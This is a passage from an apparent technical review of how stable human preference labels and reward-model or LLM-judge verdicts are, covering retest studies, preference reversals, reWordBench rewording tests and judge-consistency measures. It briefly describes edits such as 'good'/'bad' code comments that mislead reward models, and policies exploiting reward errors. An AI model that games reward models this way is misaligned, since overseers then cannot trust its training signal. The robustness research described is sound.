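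The rater therefore agrees with themselves 82% of the time. A reward model that matched the rater's stable view perfectly would match 90% of single labels, because the other 10% are slips, and no model can be expected to do better. A model that matches 85% of the labels therefore matches the stable view more often than that. If it matches the view with probability a, and its errors are unrelated to the slips, then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.85, so a is about 0.94.

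In practice, a tester observes the self-agreement rate s and works back to the limit q:

q = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

With self-agreement of 68%, for example, the limit is 80%. The formula overstates the limit when some questions are harder than others. If raters always give the same answer to half the questions and flip a coin on the rest, they agree with themselves 75% of the time. The formula then gives a limit of 85%, but the best possible model would match only 75% of the labels. Raters who remember their earlier answers also make the limit look too high. A real change of mind has the opposite effect, because it lowers self-agreement even if both answers were accurate when the rater gave them.

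Asking each question more than once raises the limit. If each answer is right with probability 0.9, the majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. Asking three times triples the cost of labeling, and it would not help on questions that raters answer at random.

### Stable averages, unstable people

Environmental and health economists often repeat their surveys. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) asked people in Germany five questions about the effects of wind power on the landscape. Each question offered three alternatives described by five attributes. The same people answered the questions again eleven months later and made the same choice 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picking.

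A similar figure can occur without a long gap between questions. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports a survey that included one choice twice, and 57.9% of the answers matched. Yet the share choosing each option changed by only a few percentage points. The share choosing one treatment fell by 0.6 points and the other by 3.3, while the share choosing neither rose from 3.9% to 7.9%. Someone who saw only these totals could not tell that about four in ten answers had changed.

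The same thing happens with utility functions. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, 83% of people gave the same answer both times when asked whether death or the worst health state was preferable. The researchers also calculated each person's anchoring factor, which fixes where death falls on their utility scale. The average was −0.09 the first time and −0.14 the second, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.12. This correlation is 1 when everyone repeats their own number and near 0 when a person's two numbers are no more alike than numbers from two different people.

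Answers to gambles on health were more consistent in *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, which re-interviewed 21 people in Lebanon after three to four weeks. The average utility changed by less than 0.01 and the intraclass correlation was 0.67, but six of the 21 reversed the order of two very bad health states. In *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, the average certainty equivalent for a gamble with unknown probabilities went from 28.7 to 29.1 after nine days. Individual answers can change a lot in both directions while the average stays this steady, so the average is weak evidence that any one person was consistent.

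People seem to repeat choices more reliably than amounts. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same yes-or-no answer about being tested when asked again, but only 25 of 43 chose the same payment band and 14 of 42 named exactly the same amount. Part of this difference arises because almost everyone wanted the test, so most yes-or-no answers would have matched anyway. If labelers price improvements, the difference is still a reason to ask them again before training a reward model on their numbers.

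### Who should get the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied moral judgments of the kind developers collect to build decision aids. Participants saw two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, they made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

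The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's own most common answer. It was above 99% for three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants always gave the same answer on each of the six pairs. These figures are higher than the rate at which two of a person's answers would agree. If everyone matched their usual answer 86% of the time, two of a person's answers would agree about 76% of the time. Stability also cannot fall below 50%, and someone who answered a pair twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average.

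Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people typically took 8 seconds to give an answer that differed from their usual one and 6 seconds to give one that matched it. They were least consistent when the two patients scored about equally on the weights that the researchers had inferred from their other choices. This complicates fitting a utility function, because close choices reveal the most about a person's weights. Easy choices are stable but reveal little, because nearly any reasonable set of weights predicts them.

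Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 73.4% |
| An invented person who follows a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.6% |

The invented person's preferences never changed, so the 11% shortfall from 100% in the last row comes entirely from fitting a model to a few dozen choices. Only the further drop to 79.6% is evidence that real people's preferences changed. The difference between people also looks smaller than it should, because the models used to compare them were fitted to up to ten times as much data and so contained less fitting noise.

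*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models had higher error rates when predicting the choices of the least stable group than those of the most stable group, by 16 percentage points for small networks trained on one person each and by 5 points for a language model trained on everyone. Two-thirds of the people who had passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, so those who remained may have been unusually conscientious.

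Some participants came to rely more on the one feature they cared about most. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case the later ones are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle this and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

### Repeat labels for language models

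*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of people's judgments of chatbot responses. People compared pairs of responses to their own past questions. Some responses were written with access to personal details and some without. Three days later, ten people judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate of agreement was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

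The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. Self-agreement of 74% implies that accuracy is limited to about 85%, well above the model's score. But the 74% comes from only 46 comparisons. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%, which puts the limit between 72% and 91%, so the model might already be about as accurate as the labels allow. Dropping the "slightly better" pairs makes the test less noisy, but it also removes the close calls that would show how people weigh one quality against another.

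Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses (unrelated to the PRISM study of judges' instructions). They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

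The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent scores of identical exchanges by their likely cause. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, as with the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. For instance, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, not all labels, and the sorting depends on the researchers' reading of each exchange.

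If wavering were random, it would cancel out across many raters. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, illustrates how well pooling labels can work. When its researchers split the labels into random halves, the preferences estimated from each half had a reliability of 0.97 or higher. They add that this figure is not a limit on how well the labels could be predicted.

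In a second dataset, however, Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that did not cancel out. People rated how harmful various prompts were, and those who rated similar prompts less consistently also rated harm about 13 points lower. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could arise because someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the consistent raters were not necessarily right. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

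*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using repeat labels to monitor and pay annotators. Instead of paying an expert to check the work, the employer asks annotators to label some items twice and rewards them when their two labels agree. The paper proves that this can give better guarantees than expert checks if careful annotators are consistent enough. However, a careless annotator who always picks the longer response would also be consistent, and would receive full pay.

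### Refitting the reward model

Asking a trained scalar reward model the same question again is pointless, because it returns the same number. The counterpart of re-elicitation is to train the model again with something changed and see which scores move:

| What changes | What moving scores indicate |
|---|---|
| The random seed | The data leave these scores open, and chance in training settles them |
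| The sample of comparisons, redrawn from the same data | A few comparisons have a large influence |
| New labels from the same raters | The raters waver |
| Labels from other raters | The scores depend on who was asked |

The invented kidney chooser illustrates why a tester should first change only the random seed and count how many rankings reverse. If 5% do, a 7% reversal after relabeling is weak evidence that the raters changed their judgments.

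The tester should also compare score gaps instead of raw scores. Suppose three refits score response A at 2.0, 5.1 and −0.9, and response B at 1.0, 4.0 and −2.0. Each response's raw score has a standard deviation of about 3 across the refits, but the gaps are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. The refits differ almost entirely by a constant added to every score, which comparisons don't determine.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares current methods for finding out how uncertain a reward model's scores are. Training a large model many times is expensive, so most of these methods refit only part of it:

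- An ensemble of heads keeps one language model fixed and trains several small networks on top of it, each from a different random start.
- An ensemble of adapters trains several small sets of adjustments to the language model's own layers.
- Dropout switches off random parts of one trained model each time it scores a response.
- A Bayesian head calculates the spread of plausible weights for a single final layer.

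Each method gives a response an average score and a spread, which together define an interval. If A scores 2.0 with a spread of 0.3 and B scores 1.2 with a spread of 0.2, intervals that extend one spread on either side of the average run from 1.7 to 2.3 and from 1.0 to 1.4. They don't overlap, so the ranking of A above B counts as confident. For scores within these intervals, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A between 57% and 79%. If the intervals were twice as wide, they would overlap and the ranking would count as uncertain.

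The researchers scored methods higher for being confident when right and lower for being confident when wrong. They trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench, and no method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The gains from using larger models diminished with size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test whether the intervals help during reinforcement learning.

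Developers already refit reward models with new seeds and resampled data, which they usually call uncertainty estimation. Boerstler, Keswani and their colleagues refitted models of kidney choices to new answers from the same people. Asking a language reward model's raters again and retraining the model on their new answers is a proposal by analogy with that work.

Replacing the raters is easier when they are AI systems. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes preference data built from an AI judge's assessments of legal answers. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs using independent assessments from other judges, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and 1.2% reversed. This suggests that the preferences depend little on the choice of judge, but language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

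### How stable scores can share a bias

Suppose every refit overrates long answers by 1.0, and each adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The refits differ by about 0.5, so a tester might conclude that the scores are accurate to within about 0.5. Averaging 25 refits cuts the noise to 0.1 but leaves the bias at 1.0. If the raters favored long answers, or if all the refits start from one language model that represents length and quality in much the same way, changing the seed won't expose the error. *RewardUQ* cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it.

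People can make the same mistake each time they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader. This person would pass any retest. Labels from other raters might reveal the problem if those raters read the word differently, but not if everyone shares the misreading.

### Returning contradictory answers

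When someone's answers contradict each other, decision analysts show them the contradiction and ask them to revise their answers. Keeney and Raiffa explain in their textbook that this usually works because "the respondent usually feels fuzzier about some of his answers than others". The person can change the answers they are less sure of and keep the rest.

In *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001) tested this with members of the public and students. When people gave ratios for how bad one condition was relative to another, their answers failed the chained check. On average, they judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as total blindness, and total blindness to be 0.174 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these gives 0.024, but comparing one-eye blindness directly with being blind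 and deaf gave 0.106.

In one experiment, interviewers pointed out such conflicts to 22 people and asked whether they could remove them while still giving their true opinions. Nearly all were willing to try. On a logarithmic measure where 0 is perfect consistency, average inconsistency fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for ratings marked on a line. For person trade-offs, which ask how many cures of a milder condition would do as much good as ten cures of a worse one, it fell from 1.06 to 0.46.

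People might have achieved this just by adjusting their numbers to satisfy the interviewer, so the next experiment tested whether the training carried over. Sixty students rated one set of conditions, such as forms of paralysis, both by marking a line and by stating ratios. Some then reviewed contradictions in their line ratings, some in their ratios, and a control group reviewed nothing. Everyone then rated a new set of conditions, such as forms of blindness and deafness, so the trained students could not become more consistent just by adjusting their earlier numbers. Compared with the control group, they still became more consistent in the method they had reviewed and, to a lesser extent, in the other one.

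Baron and colleagues stress that internal consistency does not imply validity. Closer agreement between methods would be a better sign of validity, and in the interview experiment the average difference between line ratings and person trade-offs fell from 0.187 to 0.151. However, repairing the ratios made no detectable contribution to this improvement, which seems to have come from a separate exercise in comparing differences between conditions. That exercise lowered the exaggerated line ratings.

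Anderson and Clemen propose a fuller procedure in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, and health researchers are testing simpler feedback. In *Guidance or Misdirection?*, Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026) offered 626 heart-failure patients a choice between two devices with risks and no benefits, or no device. More than half chose a device. The researchers gave half of these patients feedback and a chance to revise, to compare their later choices with those of the other half.

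The "misdirection" in that title is a real risk. *An empirical comparison of utility assessment programs* (1994) found that people to some extent follow a program's recommendation even when it conflicts with their intuitive judgment. Programs that showed users their inconsistencies and made them revise their answers produced utility functions that users accepted more readily. Users' acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a revised function is right, since revising seems to increase acceptance.

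In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately influenced raters, trying to make their choices fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. People compared short clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained fifty for reaching its goal. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with more points, while others assume that they prefer the clip with better decisions. These assumptions can favour different clips, because one clip may earn more points by picking up coins while the other makes better progress towards the goal.

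The researchers showed people the relevant totals, trained them to apply one standard, or reworded the question. Each approach brought choices closer to at least one of the standards. But in a follow-up, people trained on one task did not apply the standard to a new one, possibly because they were tired. This training carried over less well than Baron's.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The distinction is clear in a game with a published scoring rule. No such rule exists for judging whether a chatbot's advice is kind, and training people to answer differently might change what they value.

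### Are preferences discovered or constructed?

Whether that matters depends on an old dispute over whether people have an internal scale that questions distort. Baron and colleagues assume they do. On this view, an analyst who removes the distortions discovers the person's preferences, and a contradiction means that at least one answer was a mistake. Easy kidney choices were almost perfectly stable, which fits this view, as does the way consistency spreads from one method to another.

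The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argue that people often lack a complete set of existing preferences and construct an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to reward modeling. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to some political questions, months apart, were close to random. If a preference does not exist until someone asks about it, repeated questioning may create the stability it appears to measure. In *Choice consistency and preference stability in test-retests of discrete choice experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet surveyed the same people three times over two years. The complexity of a choice affected consistency less over time, and Brouwer and colleagues attribute this mostly to people learning and refining their preferences.

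Defenders of current practice reply that a wavering rater still provides information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for people weighing real considerations, but they object to treating random scores for a greeting, or answers that change with the order of the responses, as weak preferences. More elaborate statistical models could account for such effects, but only after someone collects the repeated labels that reveal them.

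Neither view explains all the results. About four-fifths of the disagreement between Baron's two methods remained after consistency training, which is a lot if both were measuring one internal scale. But people who made up every answer on the spot would not choose the same kidney patient 99% of the time. Most likely, people have firm preferences about some comparisons and form the rest when asked, which is close to what Keeney and Raiffa meant by fuzziness.

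A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to different consistency programs, then asking everyone the same questions again weeks later without any program. If the programs had uncovered existing preferences, the groups should give similar answers. If each group still leaned towards its own program's recommendations, the programs would have helped create the preferences, and the developer would have to justify the choice of program as well as the labels.

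## Changing the wording or the method of asking

Re-elicitation repeats a question exactly, so it can't show whether an answer depends on how the question was asked. If people construct some of their preferences on the spot, a new wording or a new kind of question may produce a different preference. Description invariance means that people evaluate an option the same way however it is worded. A patient who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate should also accept it when told it has a 10% death rate. Procedure invariance means that different methods of asking give the same preference order. Someone who picks one holiday over another should also be willing to pay more for it.

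A tester checks description invariance by changing the wording while keeping the task the same. Checking procedure invariance involves changing the task, for instance from choosing between two answers to scoring each one, without changing the wording. A generative judge can fail both tests, but a scalar reward model can fail only the test of description invariance because it can only give scores.

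### Choosing and pricing

The best-known failures of procedure invariance involve simple bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth almost the same on average. This is one of their pairs:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
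| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In one experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six pairs, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. When they had chosen the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher in 83% of cases. These cases are preference reversals, because the students ranked the same two bets in opposite orders when choosing and when pricing.

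Indifference doesn't explain the result. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think reversals occur because people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. On average, selling prices were $3.56 above the average value for long shots and 7 cents below it for safe bets. A second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, supported this explanation. The amounts people could lose strongly affected their choices but not their prices, and the relative size of the winnings affected their prices but not their choices. Reversals were less common with buying prices, which tend to be lower, but still followed 51% of choices of the safe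 bet.

In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later interviewed one student who had chosen the safe bet in all three rounds. He had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, and he said he was satisfied with his answers. He would have passed a retest of his choices or of which bet he priced higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* replicated the reversals in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average.

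### Choosing and matching

Trade-off probes can fail in a related way when a matching question and a direct choice imply different preferences. In a matching question, the person fills in a missing value that would make two options equally good. Suppose one answer gets nine of ten facts right in 900 words, and another gets seven right in 300 words. A tester hides the length of the more accurate answer and asks a reader what length would make the two equally good. If she says 700 words, she should prefer the short answer to the accurate one at 900 words. But when asked to choose between them, she may still pick the accurate answer because she cares most about accuracy.

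*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) showed that people favor the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when matching. This is known as the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the finding to other tasks. Judgments of how strongly people prefer one option resembled choices, judgments of what an option is worth in money resembled matching, and ratings fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* suggests that the effect occurs because people give the most important attribute more weight when their task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

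Reward models usually learn from choices, while trade-off probes and questions about willingness to pay are closer to matching. A reward model could therefore reproduce its raters' choices perfectly and still imply different exchange rates from the ones those raters state. A tester who finds such a mismatch should turn the trade-off into a choice between two written answers and show it to the raters before concluding that the model is wrong. To measure how much the method matters, a developer could fit one reward model to a group's choices and another to the same group's matching answers, then compare how they rank new responses. This proposed test is modeled on the experiments on people.

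### Rewording what a reward model reads

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests description invariance directly on reward models. It alters the response pairs in RewardBench, each of which has a known better response, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The edits used to measure exchange rates, by contrast, are meant to change the score. Some of *reWordBench*'s edits follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate the noise in real inputs, for example through typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The rest apply to particular subjects. In Python code, for instance, *reWordBench* renames variables and removes spaces without changing the program's behavior.

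Wu and colleagues mainly compared rankings instead of raw scores, because few edits leave a response exactly as good as before. Adding ten quotation marks to an answer doesn't change its meaning but makes it uglier, so a slightly lower score might be fair. If both responses get the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher. Rankings also don't depend on the undetermined constant for each prompt, which could shift harmlessly when the prompt is reworded.

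The mathematics problems show how a reward model can do well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. In every problem, the correct response gave its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect response gave it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on format would have dropped almost to zero, so the content still decided most pairs, but the format must have decided more than a fifth of them.

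They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones, all near the top of the RewardBench rankings, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Large and small models of both kinds lost similar amounts of accuracy, and in many cases they did worse than guessing. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits, so a developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score might have chosen a different one after a change of punctuation. Some edits hardly affected the rankings but changed the scores a lot, which could still matter in reinforcement learning because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

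Some failures are more worrying than others. One edit adds the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the incorrect one. A model that fails this test is easy to mislead, but the comments add a new difference between the programs, so the edit tests resistance to tricks more than description invariance. A language model or translation program produced the paraphrases and translations, and the researchers checked only a few by hand, so part of the lost accuracy may come from edits that changed the meaning. Swapping the answer formats and renaming variables are cleaner tests because they change nothing of substance.

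### Penalizing differences between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. Their training data gave each response a rating, and a language model wrote a paraphrase of each response. The training loss for one response was:

loss = (score − rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

They set α to 10. Suppose a response has a rating of 4, and the model scores it 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.2. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, so training mostly pulls the two scores together. A model that gave every response the same score would have a penalty of zero, so the first term is needed to keep the scores tied to the ratings.

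These are the accuracies of the ordinary model and the penalized one on the original pairs and on the altered pairs:

| | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, altered | Penalized, original | Penalized, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

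The penalized model did worse in every category of the original benchmark, but better on the altered pairs in every category except safety, which its training data did not specifically cover. Its accuracy also fell less on kinds of edits not used in training. For paraphrases, the loss of accuracy shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points in ordinary chat, barely changed in difficult chat, and grew slightly in reasoning.

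Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings as the originals helped less than the penalty did. This suggests that most of the penalty's benefit came from comparing the two scores directly rather than from having more text.

To test the penalty in practice, Wu and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses. They also fine-tuned a system on the chosen responses. A language model compared the results, and the penalized reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against the ordinary one. This is encouraging, although the same language model had also written the paraphrases used in training. A comparison by human readers would be stronger evidence.

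### When a judge's scores and comparisons disagree

A developer can ask a generative judge to score each response out of five or to pick the better of two responses, and the two methods often give different answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of inconsistency. One of them, the conflict ratio, is the share of pairs in which the scores and the direct comparison disagree. It includes pairs in which the judge prefers the lower-scoring response, prefers one of two responses with equal scores, or calls two responses equal after giving them different scores.

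Their non-transitivity ratio applies only to comparisons. It is the share of sets of four or five responses that include at least one trio whose comparisons contradict each other. The contradiction may be a cycle or a broken tie, in which the judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C.

| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | Sets of four with a contradiction | Sets of five with a contradiction |
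|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.7% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.7% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 23.3% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% | 24.3% |

These figures can make a judge look more inconsistent than it is. A set of five responses contains ten sets of three, so a low rate of contradiction among threes produces a higher rate among fives. If 1.6% of threes contained a contradiction, independently of each other, then 1 − 0.984¹⁰ ≈ 15% of fives would contain at least one, which is about the rate for the largest Llama. The conflict ratio also counts some cases that are barely contradictions. If a judge would score two responses 4.4 and 3.6 but can only give whole numbers, it gives both a 4, and it can still reasonably prefer the first when comparing them directly. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were more clearly inconsistent,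 because they ranked the two bets in opposite orders under the two methods of asking.

Wang and colleagues address this loss of detail by using the average score instead of the most likely one. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and these probabilities weight the average. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, the average is 4.4. If the other 40% is on a 3, the average is 3.6. The researchers also have the judge use a 100-point scale and then convert the scores to the original scale.

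For comparisons, one method is to show the judge each pair in both orders and add up each response's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better and B a 20% chance when A comes first, but gives A 40% and B 50% when B comes first. The usual method would record a tie, because the two orders produce different winners. Adding the probabilities gives 1.1 for A and 0.7 for B, so A wins.

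With the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge, these changes reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%, and contradictions in sets of five from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement with the human-checked verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%, so removing most of a judge's contradictions evidently does not remove most of its mistakes. The smallest Llama's agreement rose more, from 72.1% to 78.9%. But a tie counted as wrong whenever the human-checked verdict had a winner, so a method that breaks ties would tend to gain something on this measure anyway.

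A judge's scores and comparisons agree much more often when the answers differ widely. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using answers from six models of very different ability and then six answers from a single capable model. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its comparisons 78% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second, and no other judge did better in either. In selection and reinforcement learning, all the candidates come from one system, as in the second case.

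### Cycles that an average hides

A judge's average rate of contradiction can also conceal large differences between prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news documents, which gives 56 sets of three per document. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of these sets formed a cycle on average, depending on the judge. But each judge produced at least one cycle on between a third and a half of the documents.

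| Judge | Average share of threes in a cycle | Documents with at least one cycle | Documents expected if cycles were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.8% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 2.2% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the 56 threes as independent. For Llama, it is 1 − 0.992⁵⁶, or 36%. Llama's figure of one document in three is therefore about what its low average rate would produce by chance. Mistral's cycles are concentrated in fewer documents than chance would produce. On its worst document, 30% of threes formed a cycle. Random choices would average 25%, so Mistral's comparisons for that document contained no usable ranking.

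Gupta and Kumar then removed the cycles by choosing the ranking that overruled the fewest comparisons. Overall, this did not bring the judges closer to the human ranking of the eight summarizing systems: Llama ordered one more pair of systems correctly, GPT-4o mini ordered one fewer, and the other judges did not change. They conclude that cycles are more useful for finding documents that a person should check. The study is small and all four judges are older models, so its rates may not hold for current ones.

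### Is an inconsistent judge a bad judge?

Feng and colleagues think that consistency can largely replace human labels in evaluating judges. Human labels are expensive and people disagree, so they built a test that needs none. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all fifteen pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. The first measure is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Such a change is a failure of description invariance, since only the presentation has changed. The second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a proper ranking, with ties allowed.

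The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six different models and on 25% when they all came from one model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 22% and 57%. A complete run takes less than an hour and costs under $7, while Feng and colleagues estimate that human experts would cost about $82,000 for the same work.

They justify the second measure logically. If a correct ranking exists, the correct verdicts contain no contradictions, so a judge must have made at least as many mistakes as the number of verdicts that need changing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder answers, that number averages 4.1 out of 30, so at least about 14% of its verdicts must be wrong. This is only a minimum, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer has no verdicts that need changing, however many mistakes it makes.

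Their stronger evidence is an empirical comparison of thirteen judges, in which the more consistent judges tended to make fewer mistakes. The rate of changed verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes wrong answers written to look appealing, and 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2.

Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students, whose verdicts changed on 33% of the harder pairs. They take this as a sign that human judgments are not a reliable standard. However, they gave the two orders of each pair to different people so no one would remember an earlier answer. The 33% therefore combines disagreement between people with any inconsistency within each person and can't be compared directly with Gemini's 25%.

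Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that overall inconsistency is a poor way to choose a judge, because it occurs mostly on pairs that hardly affect the ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response whose score is 0.2 higher than the other's should win 55% of comparisons, and one whose score is 4 higher should win 98%. Reversing a win for the higher-scoring response makes the data only e^0.2 = 1.2 times less likely in the first case, which barely moves the fitted scores, but e⁴ = 55 times less likely in the second. Reversals on close pairs also tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

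They illustrated this with simulated judges that all agreed with a human on exactly 60% of pairs. Judges that erred mainly on close pairs recovered the human ranking well, while those that erred mainly on pairs far apart did much worse.

They then had six language models rank 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays that people had graded. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. When its verdict changed, it almost always preferred whichever text came first. Yet its final ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Showing each pair in both orders had turned Gemma's bias into ties, and its verdicts on pairs that were far apart in readability were enough to rank the texts.

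Brocai and Becker found almost no cycles. Nearly all the contradictions were broken ties, which they consider reasonable in many cases. Suppose three essays deserve scores of 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6, and a judge can detect only differences above 0.5. It will rate the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the third to the first. A measure that counts this as an error penalizes the judge for reporting ties between essays it can't tell apart.

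The two studies seem to conflict, but they measured different things:

| | Feng and colleagues | Brocai and Becker |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Thirteen, from 4 billion parameters up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six smaller models, each tested on two sets of texts |
| Standard of quality | Few errors on individual pairs | Agreement with a human ranking of 200 texts |
| How well overall consistency predicts quality | 0.80 and 0.89 | 0.56 |
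| How well consistency on distant pairs predicts quality | Not measured separately | 0.90 |

The comparison with LLMBar used consistency on the easier answers, which came from models of very different ability. Most of those pairs were probably far apart in quality, so the result fits Brocai and Becker's finding that consistency on distant pairs is what predicts a good ranking. Feng and colleagues' judges also differed widely in general ability, which may explain some of the correlation, since abler judges could be both more consistent and more accurate. The 0.56 figure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but this is weak evidence that overall consistency is uninformative, because a study with only twelve data points could easily miss a moderate relationship.

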